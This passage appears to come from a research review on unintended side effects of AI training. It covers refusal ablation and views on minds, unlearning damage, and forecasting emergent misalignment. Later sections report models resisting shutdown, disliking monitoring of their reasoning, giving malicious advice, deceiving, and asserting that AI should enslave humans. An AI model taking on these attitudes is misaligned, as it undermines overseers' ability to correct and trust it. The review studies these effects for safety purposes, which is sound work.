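This gives 26 percent for animals, 26 percent for chatbots, 22 percent for technology, 27 percent for natural objects and 19 percent for humans. In Llama, the figures were 11 percent for animals and 12 percent for humans, and in the smaller Gemma they were 43 and 39 percent. Only the larger Gemma showed a clear difference between the two, with 17 percent for animals and 2 percent for humans. So the results in two of the three models look much like a general shift toward higher numbers.

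The pooled estimate for humans is also too uncertain to show that nothing changed. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.53 to +1.50, and the upper end is close to the estimated change for animals.

Plisiecki and colleagues have separate evidence that a model's general tendency to agree matters in this kind of test. Raw questionnaire scores correlated with that tendency at about 0.6. They adjusted for it using only four questions, so the adjustment may not remove the whole effect.

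A general change in agreement doesn't explain all the results, though. The placebo statements probably used the same affirm-or-deny wording as the statements about minds, and if so, such a change should have moved the placebo direction too. The answers to the supernatural questions don't fit a uniform rise either, since belief in vampires rose by 0.70 points and belief in the Loch Ness monster by only 0.10.

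But an explanation based on minds doesn't fit those answers much better. Belief in crystal healing rose by 0.51 points and belief in astrology by 0.53, more than the 0.35 rise for ghosts, even though crystals and star signs aren't usually supposed to have minds. Perhaps the refusal direction also carries some general caution about unsupported claims, which would affect belief in both vampires and crystal healing.

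A simple test would be to give the models the placebo questions as a questionnaire. If switching off refusal also raises a model's rating of a robot's durability, part of the effect on its views of animals is probably a general tendency to agree.

Another limitation is that Kim and colleagues tested smaller models than the ones most people use. Plisiecki and colleagues found that among finished models, larger ones agreed less with "unsafe" statements about themselves (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while in base models size made almost no difference. In one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, training lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.08. If attitudes to animals follow what models say about themselves, larger models may show a bigger shift than the ones Kim and colleagues tested.

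### Where the March and July estimates differ

Both papers use the same three models and most of the same questions. The table compares the estimated changes after the researchers switched off refusal. In March, they tested the models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| | March, with reasoning | March, without reasoning | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | +1.62 | +1.59 | +1.55 |
| Chatbots | +2.28 | +2.10 | +1.98 |
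| Humans | +0.74 | +0.59 | +0.57 |
| Belief in God | +2.94 | +0.43 | +0.23 |

The result for animals is stable. The estimated change for humans was fairly similar in March and July, though it was borderline significant in March (p = 0.050) and not significant in July (p = 0.30). Neither paper is good evidence that attribution of mind to humans stayed the same.

The result for belief in God is much less stable. In March, Kim and colleagues reported that models were "much more likely" to express it without refusal, based on a rise of 2.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of that rise came from the smaller Gemma, whose score rose by 6.00 points when it reasoned first and did not change when it didn't. The larger Gemma's score did not change with reasoning.

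The July paper is inconsistent about the scale for this question. The main text describes a six-point scale, while the supplement describes four answers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. A detailed table also lists the increase as 0.33 instead of 0.23. On a six-point scale, an increase of 0.23 is about 5 percent of the range. Asking one question 100 times gives a precise average for that question, but a differently worded question about God might give a different result.

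The March and July geometric results agree, though their figures differ. In March the researchers reported that the angle had grown from 97 to 122 degrees in Llama's last layer, while the July figures of 100 and 110 degrees are averages over all 32 layers.

### Making models claim to be conscious

In July, Kim and colleagues also steered the models toward claiming consciousness, using a direction derived from answers that affirm or deny it. This roughly doubled the effects of switching off refusal. The rating for animals rose to 7.54, well above the human average, and the rating for technology rose to 6.82, almost as high as the steered models' rating for humans (7.11).

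The researchers take this as a sign that denying consciousness contributes to the original shift, but leave open whether it is the cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in Llama, the consciousness direction already overlaps with the one for attributing minds to other things (cosine about 0.26). Steering along the first therefore directly moves the model along the second, whatever the model represents about itself. Šekrst similarly objects that, because the direction comes from contrasting two kinds of answer, steering shows that a claim of consciousness depends on the model's readiness to make that claim, not on any state the claim describes.

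Steering also lowered accuracy on one of the two tests of reasoning about mental states by 6.8 points from 40.5 percent. The drop was statistically significant, but the July paper's abstract doesn't mention it. Switching off refusal caused no such drop.

Steered models also gave more human-like answers to 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. For example, their answers on life after death moved from mostly no to mostly yes, as in the human sample. The researchers measured the distance between human and model answers as

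Distance = Σ P(human answer) × log [P(human answer) / P(model answer)]

This measure heavily penalizes confident answers. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 99 percent has a distance of about 0.43, while one that gives yes and no 50 percent each has a distance of about 0.19. An intervention that makes a model less certain can therefore make it score as more human-like even if its opinions get no closer to the majority's.

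Training a model to claim consciousness is a stronger test than steering, because it resembles what developers do. Chua, Betley and colleagues did this in *The consciousness cluster* (2026). *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the trained models began to express preferences that appeared nowhere in the training text. They expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration, but remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models.

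This result supports the idea that what a model learns to say about itself can change its other attitudes. It doesn't establish that training a model to deny consciousness has opposite effects of the same size, and the preferences are about how the model itself is treated, not how animals are treated.

Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" and trained copies with the reward reversed, so that the copies gave cold, machine-like answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds. The machine-like copies scored 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 0.4 to 3.6 points higher on ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias. The human-like models answered slightly more accurately in a test where users often stated their own opinions.

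These differences are small, but the design is better for finding causes than switching off refusal, because the two copies of a model start from the same point and differ in what the training rewards. Ishikawa and colleagues did not ask about animals or religion. Giving their models the questionnaire on minds would directly test whether learning to deny having feelings lowers a model's rating of a cheetah's feelings.

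### Targeted training data and the dispute over the shifts

According to Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*, the July study proposes more targeted training data that discourages models from claiming consciousness but rewards them for acknowledging the minds of animals. A developer could pair a question about the model's own feelings with one about a cow's, and train a different answer to each. The idea is plausible because, in the refusal experiments described earlier, harmless prompts closely matched to the harmful ones reduced false refusals far better than general instructions did, but Live Science does not report any test of it. It might also work if ordinary refusal training turned out to be the cause, though developers would then be correcting a symptom and leaving the cause in place.

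Developers would have to decide which of these shifts are unwanted before correcting any of them, because some are arguably intended. Kim and colleagues describe one safety goal as keeping models from encouraging users to see minds in AI systems generally, so a low rating for chatbots is part of that goal. Several survey questions ask models about their own happiness or sense of control over their lives. A model trained not to claim feelings should score low on these, although Kim and colleagues suggest the low scores may indicate negative psychological dispositions.

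Belief in God is harder to classify. One available answer is "I believe in God now, and I always have", which would misstate a chatbot's past whether or not God exists. A low score might reflect honesty about being a machine. Kim and colleagues are more concerned that models will handle religious discussions badly and give too little weight to beliefs that many people hold. That concern is reasonable, but measuring how well a model explains or discusses a religion would be a better test of it. They concede that reducing belief in witches or werewolves may be appropriate, but argue that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable beliefs is disputed.

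The lower ratings for animals are the clearest candidate for a harmful collateral shift, because the training was not meant to change what models say about animals, and there is good evidence that many animals have minds. However, the average answer of 500 Americans is a poor standard for judging whether a fish has free will. Nell Watson, an AI researcher interviewed by Live Science, worries that models used in agriculture or logistics could discount animals' interests without anyone noticing. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models choosing whether to save a human or a chimpanzee gave more weight to cognitive capacities than people did. Lower ratings might therefore affect decisions, but Kim and colleagues have not compared the decisions of their own models with and without refusal.

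Researchers also disagree about whether developers should train denials at all. DeTure calls the practice an alignment failure, arguing that a model taught to misreport its own states can't be trusted about its intentions or capabilities either. This argument assumes that the denials are false. Nobody can currently check this for denials of consciousness, though denials of preferences are easier to test. DeTure did not measure whether trained denial makes models less honest on other subjects. Šekrst argues more cautiously that a trained denial is no better evidence about a model's inner life than a trained claim of consciousness.

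Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, told Live Science that he sees more danger in people believing AI systems are conscious, because they might then grant the systems rights that make them harder to switch off. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, models that learned to claim consciousness also came to object to shutdown and monitoring, which gives developers a further reason for caution.

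## Unlearning: damage to knowledge that was meant to stay

Unlearning usually damages knowledge close to what it removes, and it can damage distant knowledge too. Researchers have measured this mostly in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measured damage depends heavily on the algorithm and the test, and a general benchmark can miss most of the damage.

### How unlearning works

Most algorithms train the model on a sum of two losses:

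Loss = (forget loss) + λ × (retain loss)

The forget loss pushes the model away from the texts in the forget set. The retain loss preserves the model's behavior on the retain set, and λ sets the strength of the retain loss. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes two common retain losses. One is ordinary training on the retain texts, and the other penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on those texts and the original model's.

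The algorithms differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the forget texts less probable. This loss has no built-in stopping point. It also gives every word equal weight, including those in phrases such as "was born in" that have little to do with the target. Gradient ascent can quickly ruin the whole model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating each forget text as a rejected answer with no preferred answer beside it. If h is again the log of how much more probable the text has become since the start of training, the loss is

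Forget loss = −(2/β) log σ(−βh)

and the push on each text is proportional to 2σ(βh). At the start, when h is 0, this equals the push in gradient ascent. It fades as the text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, only about 1 percent of the push remains once h reaches −50, so the model is less likely to collapse.

A third family works on activations, which Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish from methods that work on the model's output. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It picks a random direction u and trains the model to minimize

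‖activation on forget text − c u‖² + α ‖activation on retain text − original activation‖²

The first term replaces the model's representation of the forget texts with a meaningless one of size c. The second keeps its representation of the retain texts unchanged.

### What a retain set protects

A retain set seems to protect its own texts better than similar texts outside it. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derived this for simple models and ran experiments on image classifiers. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is the ideal control because never having seen the deleted examples would itself cause some loss of related knowledge.

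In linear regression, using gradient ascent to unlearn one example x_f raises the expected error on another example x_q by about

c (x_q · x_f)²

where c is the same for every x_q. If the vectors have length one, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much damage as one with a cosine of 0.3. Dolgova and Stich also analyzed a method that gives the forget examples random labels. Training on the full retain set at the same time repaired the predictions on the retained examples, but not on new examples close to the forget set.

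Results from language models fit the first part of this. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers on retain examples changed more when those examples were closer to the forget set in the model's activations. *GONE* (2026) found a 10 percent gap in answer probability between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. Similar wording alone may cause damage. According to earlier work described in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), removing the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?"

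Adding more retain texts of the same general kind may not help much. When *RA$^2$* (2026) cut the number of Wikipedia texts from 500 to 25 and repeated them more often, the MMLU score barely changed (56.6 and 56.0 percent), though it was 52.9 percent with 250 texts. If the forget and retain sets overlap too much, no update can satisfy both losses. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition for this that developers can check before each step.

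### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the damage from 100 forget sets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subjects and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each set separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions. They ran gradient ascent without a retain loss, so its results show the damage when nothing in training protects the model's other knowledge.

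Su and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. They divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it, separately for the forget set, other passages from the same subject, and passages from the other nine subjects. For every model and algorithm, the average ratio was highest on the forget set and lowest on the other nine subjects.

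For gradient ascent on Llama, they also tested the unlearned models with multiple-choice questions written from the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 points |
| Distant subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 points |

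To compare runs that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues defined a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ before, evaluation texts) / log(perplexity after ÷ before, forget set)

A ratio of 0 means unlearning did no damage on the evaluation texts, and a ratio of 1 means it did as much damage there as on the forget set. The averages in the table give log 3.80 / log 5.20 ≈ 0.81 for the same subject and log 2.42 / log 5.20 ≈ 0.54 for distant subjects, so by this measure the damage on distant subjects was more than half that on the forget set.

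The damage looks milder when measured by accuracy. The drop in accuracy on distant subjects was 31 percent of the drop on the forget set, and the models could still answer 52 percent of the questions about the passages they were supposed to forget. Perplexity depends on the probability of every token, so it rises even if the model only becomes less sure of the right word, or if a few tokens become extremely improbable. Accuracy falls only when a wrong option overtakes the right one, so an answer stays correct if the probability of the right option falls from 60 to 40 percent and no other option exceeds 30.

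Gradient ascent trains the model to assign low probability to Wikipedia passages, and all the evaluation passages also came from Wikipedia. Part of the rise in perplexity on distant subjects could therefore come from damage to the model's ability to predict encyclopedia-style prose rather than to its knowledge of those subjects. Measuring perplexity on news or fiction would help separate the two.

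The decline with distance is clear in perplexity, but in accuracy the main difference is between the forget set and everything else. The other two accuracy losses differ by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy on a much larger scale, with 352,961 multiple-choice questions. The questions were generated from Wikipedia articles, up to 1,000 near each of 584 topics drawn from a set of questions related to biological weapons. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy most on questions near the target. Accuracy recovered with distance for most methods, but for two, TAR and GradDiff, it remained low at every distance. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, so a retain loss doesn't guarantee that damage stays local.

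Each method's pattern of damage was nearly the same across models. The evidence for this comes mostly from ELM, which the researchers tested in four model families, while they tested RMU in only two. The methods also reduced performance on the original weapons questions much more than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. If so, a developer could see a large drop on the target questions and a small drop on related ones, and wrongly conclude that the unlearning was precise.

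### Why milder algorithms look safer

Gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 5.20 in Llama and 12.85 in Qwen. NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65. They also did much less damage outside the forget set, but that is to be expected when they changed the models so little.

Suppose an algorithm raises perplexity on the forget set by 30 percent and has the same damage ratio as gradient ascent on distant subjects, 0.54. Perplexity on those subjects would then rise by a factor of 1.30^0.54, an increase of about 15 percent, compared with 142 percent for gradient ascent. The milder algorithm would look far safer even though its damage ratio was the same. A fair comparison would measure the damage after each algorithm had made the model forget the same amount.

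The damage ratio is a partial substitute for this, but it becomes unreliable when the model forgets very little. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5 percent, the denominator is about 0.05, and a chance 1 percent rise on the evaluation texts raises the ratio by 0.2.

### Forecasting the damage from the texts

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage ratio before unlearning, which is useful only if some forget sets do more harm than others. They report that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across forget sets, but they give the same figure for the spread between the forget set and distant subjects, and it is correct for that spread (5.20 / 2.42 = 2.15). The variation between forget sets is therefore unclear, although their results by subject show that some subjects cause wider damage than others.

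The forecast uses 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, the variety of their words, and how similar they are, and nothing from inside the model that will undergo unlearning. To measure similarity, a small separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and one feature is the distance between the average list for the forget set and the average for the evaluation set. This distance was the strongest predictor, and damage was greater when the sets were closer.

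Su and colleagues fitted three standard statistical models: ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees. Using nine subjects, they repeatedly fitted the models on eight and predicted the results for forget sets from the remaining one. They held out a tenth subject, with 10 forget sets, for a final test.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the damage ratio that the forecast explained. The second column of results is for a developer who picks the statistical model that did best in the first test. The last column gives the best result any of the three models achieved on the tenth subject, which a developer could not have known in advance.

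| Model and algorithm | Nine subjects, each left out in turn | Same statistical model, tenth subject | Best of three, tenth subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The forecast did well for one that uses only text, explaining at least half of the variation on an unseen subject in every case, though one subject is a small test. Su and colleagues recommend using it to rank forget sets by risk, not to predict exact damage. It is unclear how well the forecast ranks them, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. For gradient ascent, it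 reports 0.93 for the best case and 0.54 for Llama.

The forecast also requires many unlearning runs before it can be used. Su and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and algorithm, using 90 runs each time. That makes sense for a company that expects a steady flow of deletion requests for one model, but not for a developer who plans to unlearn one dangerous subject once.

### Knowledge holes

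Fixed benchmarks can also miss losses that are obvious to a user. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

They tested for damage to knowledge near the target by taking keywords from the forget set and having a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forget text explains how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many answers scored 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, alongside results on standard benchmarks. No answer scored 1 before unlearning.

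| Method | Nearby questions with the lowest score | MMLU | ARC-easy (science questions) | MT-Bench (written answers, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2% | 79.9 → 69.2% | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6% | 79.9 → 72.5% | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6% | 79.9 → 77.0% | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4% | 81.3 → 81.2% | 7.26 → 6.96 |

LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, and NPOGD uses NPO, each with a retain set. All three used a forget set of 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. RMU targeted weapons-related biology, and the unlearned model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

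Ko and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks hide the damage. This is right for RMU, whose benchmark scores hardly moved, but less convincing for LLMU and GAKL, which lost 7 to 11 points on easy science questions, enough to worry any developer. Scores on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points with the three methods that targeted the 50 harmful texts, so a developer who tested only on TruthfulQA would have reported an improvement. Those methods also used TruthfulQA's questions as their retain set.

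Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept only the questions with the worst answers. With RMU, 98.7 percent of the final 75 questions got the lowest score. This shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them. Auditors have also searched for unplanned side effects in a model trained to forget Harry Potter and in others trained to forget weapons knowledge.

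Retraining on the failures did not reliably fix them. After Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, it gave good answers to most of the nearby questions, but harmful answers returned in 10 percent of cases with one training loss and 90 percent with another. They then added the failures to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions with the lowest score went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, even though the retain set included 100 of those questions. These erratic results suggest that unlearning runs with slightly different retain sets can damage quite different knowledge.

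### Unlearning in one language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that forgets a fact in one language also forgets it in others. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B facts about 200 fictitious authors in one language, then used DPO in the same language or another to make it answer "I don't know" to questions about two of them. A separate model judged whether Qwen's answers matched the correct ones.

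The table shows the change in score on questions about the forgotten authors, asked in the language the model learned the facts in.

| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
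| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed more than half of what the model had learned in Turkish and nothing of what it had learned in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the effect spreads most between languages that share both a script and a language family. The table supports the role of script better than that of family, because unlearning in English had a larger effect on facts learned in Turkish, which shares only its script, than on facts learned in German, which shares both. They also report that unlearning spreads more strongly from the languages with more pretraining text, English and Chinese. That holds for English, but unlearning in Chinese had little effect on most other languages.

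Unlearning in English removed much of what the model had learned in Turkish, even though that model could answer only 11 percent of the questions in English. Xiang and colleagues think the model represents a question similarly in both languages but has trouble producing the answer in English. In support of this, models often answered much better when told to reply in the language in which they had learned the facts. Unlearning also changed mainly the later layers, where the model prepares its output.

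A developer who deletes facts about a person normally wants them gone in every language, so the zero for Chinese is a failure to reach the target, and most of this spread is not collateral damage. Collateral damage would appear in the answers about the other 198 authors, where Xiang and colleagues found only very small changes, with no consistent pattern across languages. However, the retain loss covered those authors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to knowledge outside the retain set, such as general knowledge in Turkish after unlearning in English.

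### Rare personal details

Unlearning can also work less well for some people's data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and then unlearned 1 percent of them. They tested how well an attacker could still tell the deleted emails from ones the model had never seen:

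Leakage = (attack success on unlearned model − attack success on retrained model) / attack success on retrained model

The retrained model never saw the deleted emails, so zero is ideal. Researchers usually choose the emails to delete at random, so rare details are unlikely to appear among them. Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times in the collection, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, occurs once. Wei and colleagues therefore copied the randomly chosen emails, changed only the area code, to 484, and repeated the training and unlearning with the copies.

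In most combinations of model, method and attack, leakage was at least 20 percent higher for the rare area code, though in some tests on Llama 2 it was lower. For GPT-2 and an attack based on the model's loss, leakage before unlearning was 0.190 for the original emails and 0.283 for the copies with the rare code, a difference of 49 percent. After gradient ascent, it was 0.089 and 0.140, a difference of 57 percent. The model had already memorized the copies more strongly before unlearning, and gradient ascent reduced the absolute gap from 0.093 to 0.051.

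Unlearning therefore did not create this inequality, at least in GPT-2. The inequality is an uneven intended effect rather than a collateral shift, since the same deletion gives people with unusual details less protection. "Minority" in this study means any rare value in the data, so the results don't show whether ethnic or religious minorities are at greater risk. But they give developers a reason to test deletion on rare names and places as well as on a random sample.

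## Predicting collateral shifts before training

Researchers found nearly all the shifts described so far by testing models after training. A forecast would let developers change the data or plan their tests before paying for the training. Several methods now predict better than chance which behaviors will change, so they can help developers decide what to test first, but none is accurate enough to replace testing.

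### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

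The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost no effect in weaker models. These questions tend to elicit such answers, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

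In control experiments, this misbehavior did not appear in models trained on secure code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Whether training on the same answers has a broad side effect can therefore depend on the requests paired with them. The misaligned models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could have missed the problem.

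Like training a model to write insecure code, safety training uses narrow sets of examples, so its effects might spread in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists narrow unlearning among the kinds of training that later researchers have linked to emergent misalignment. Even ordinary data can have surprising effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced an increase in dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset of business skills.

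### Why the effects spread

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. A forecaster would measure different things depending on which explanation they used.

One explanation is that many harmful behaviors share an internal direction. Training on any of them pushes the model along that direction, which strengthens the others. If so, a forecaster should measure how far the new data would push the model along it. To support this explanation, earlier researchers extracted directions from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found them very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

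Li and colleagues found that the similarity doesn't extend to every harmful dataset. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. A forecaster who relied on one general "misalignment direction" could therefore be wrong about whether a change will raise or lower misalignment.

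Another explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would give the answers in the training data, and then behaves like that character elsewhere. This fits the control experiment well, because handing over unsafe code without a warning suggests carelessness or malice, while writing it for a class does not. Other researchers also found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature, which they labeled a "toxic persona", and that this feature becomes active on unrelated questions. On this view, a forecaster should ask what the training answers imply about whoever wrote them.

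The least exotic explanation is ordinary generalization. Training changes a model's answers most on prompts that it processes much like the training prompts, as with the spread of refusals described earlier. Li and colleagues measured this in the model before fine-tuning, using the distance

d(x) = 1 − cosine(activation on prompt x, average activation on the training prompts)

The researchers took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, sorted them by distance from the training data, and divided them into groups of up to 20. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a group's distance and its harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

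This strong correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Averaging over 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them, and the researchers report the best-correlated layer for each model, although many layers show the pattern. They also found that adding a random token to the end of a question can greatly change how harmful the answer is, and distance predicts almost none of this change.

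A more basic limitation is that distance can suggest where a side effect would appear, but not whether there will be one. The secure and insecure coding datasets contain similar requests, so a new prompt is about equally far from both. Only training on the insecure dataset causes misalignment, so something about the answers must cause the difference.

Distance alone doesn't easily explain another result. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in both cases, by 52.5 percent on average. If distance were all that mattered, turning code into advice should have increased misalignment, because advice is closer to the test questions.

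Li and colleagues also argue that their results refute the persona explanation. They instructed models to act evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and checked whether harmfulness depended in the same way on distance from the insecure-code data. The table gives the correlations.

| | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
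| Instructed to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

They conclude that a prompted persona shows no trend with distance, but the average of −0.08 combines a strong negative trend in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. Instructing Olmo to be evil produced the same correlation as fine-tuning it. A persona learned from coding examples might also be stronger on prompts that resemble coding. The results do rule out a simple switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere.

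The persona and distance explanations are compatible. The persona implied by the training answers may determine the kind of side effect, while similarity to the training prompts may determine where it appears. The test questions themselves also matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterward.

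### Reading the training data

The easiest way to predict collateral shifts is to read the training examples, or have a language model read them, and guess how they will change the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Transluce, tested this with 64 small datasets. Each contained about 150 ordinary-looking examples, and training on it was known to make a small model show at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or talking as if it were the nineteenth century.

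Twenty-one machine learning researchers each read eight datasets and, for each one, picked a behavior from the list. Many datasets caused more than one of the eight listed behaviors, so the study accepted any behavior the dataset caused as a correct answer. The table also gives the results when only the behavior the dataset was selected for counts as correct.

| | Any behavior the dataset caused | Selected behavior only |
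|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing is too easy a baseline for the first column. About 67 percent of the datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also got much of its score by answering "resisting shutdown", which was its usual answer when it missed the selected behavior. The second column is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can predict side effects from data, and it still did much better than people there. Larger language models were not reliably better at the task than smaller ones.

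Ye and colleagues suspect that so many datasets increased resistance to shutdown because nearly all of this fine-tuning made the model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. Developers would benefit from testing for such common effects after any fine-tuning, regardless of the data.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that had a side effect and were hard to recognize, and collected 6,575 of them. This shows that many such datasets exist. But a developer would need to know how often a dataset chosen for ordinary reasons has a serious side effect, and the collection can't be used to estimate that rate because it leaves out datasets without side effects.

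For the same reason, a developer can't use the 86 percent figure to judge how far to trust a warning. Suppose 2 percent of ordinary datasets cause a serious side effect, and a model catches 86 percent of those but raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 datasets, it would flag about 17 harmful ones and 196 harmless ones, so only 8 percent of its warnings would be right. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, but it can't be measured from this study, which includes no harmless datasets.

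The collection offers some support for forecasting side effects from data alone. Ye and colleagues selected the datasets using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained five other models on them. The side effect appeared in all five models in 72 percent of cases, but in only 53 percent for the datasets whose effects were hardest for language models to predict. Some datasets also failed to produce the same side effect when the researchers trained the original model on them again, and a forecast based only on the data cannot predict such differences between runs.

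Looking only for harmful examples can miss the ones that most affect a model's behavior. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20 percent of examples that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. The researchers also used gradients to estimate how much each example had contributed to the misalignment. Removing the 20 percent with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent with the least raised it to almost 55 percent.

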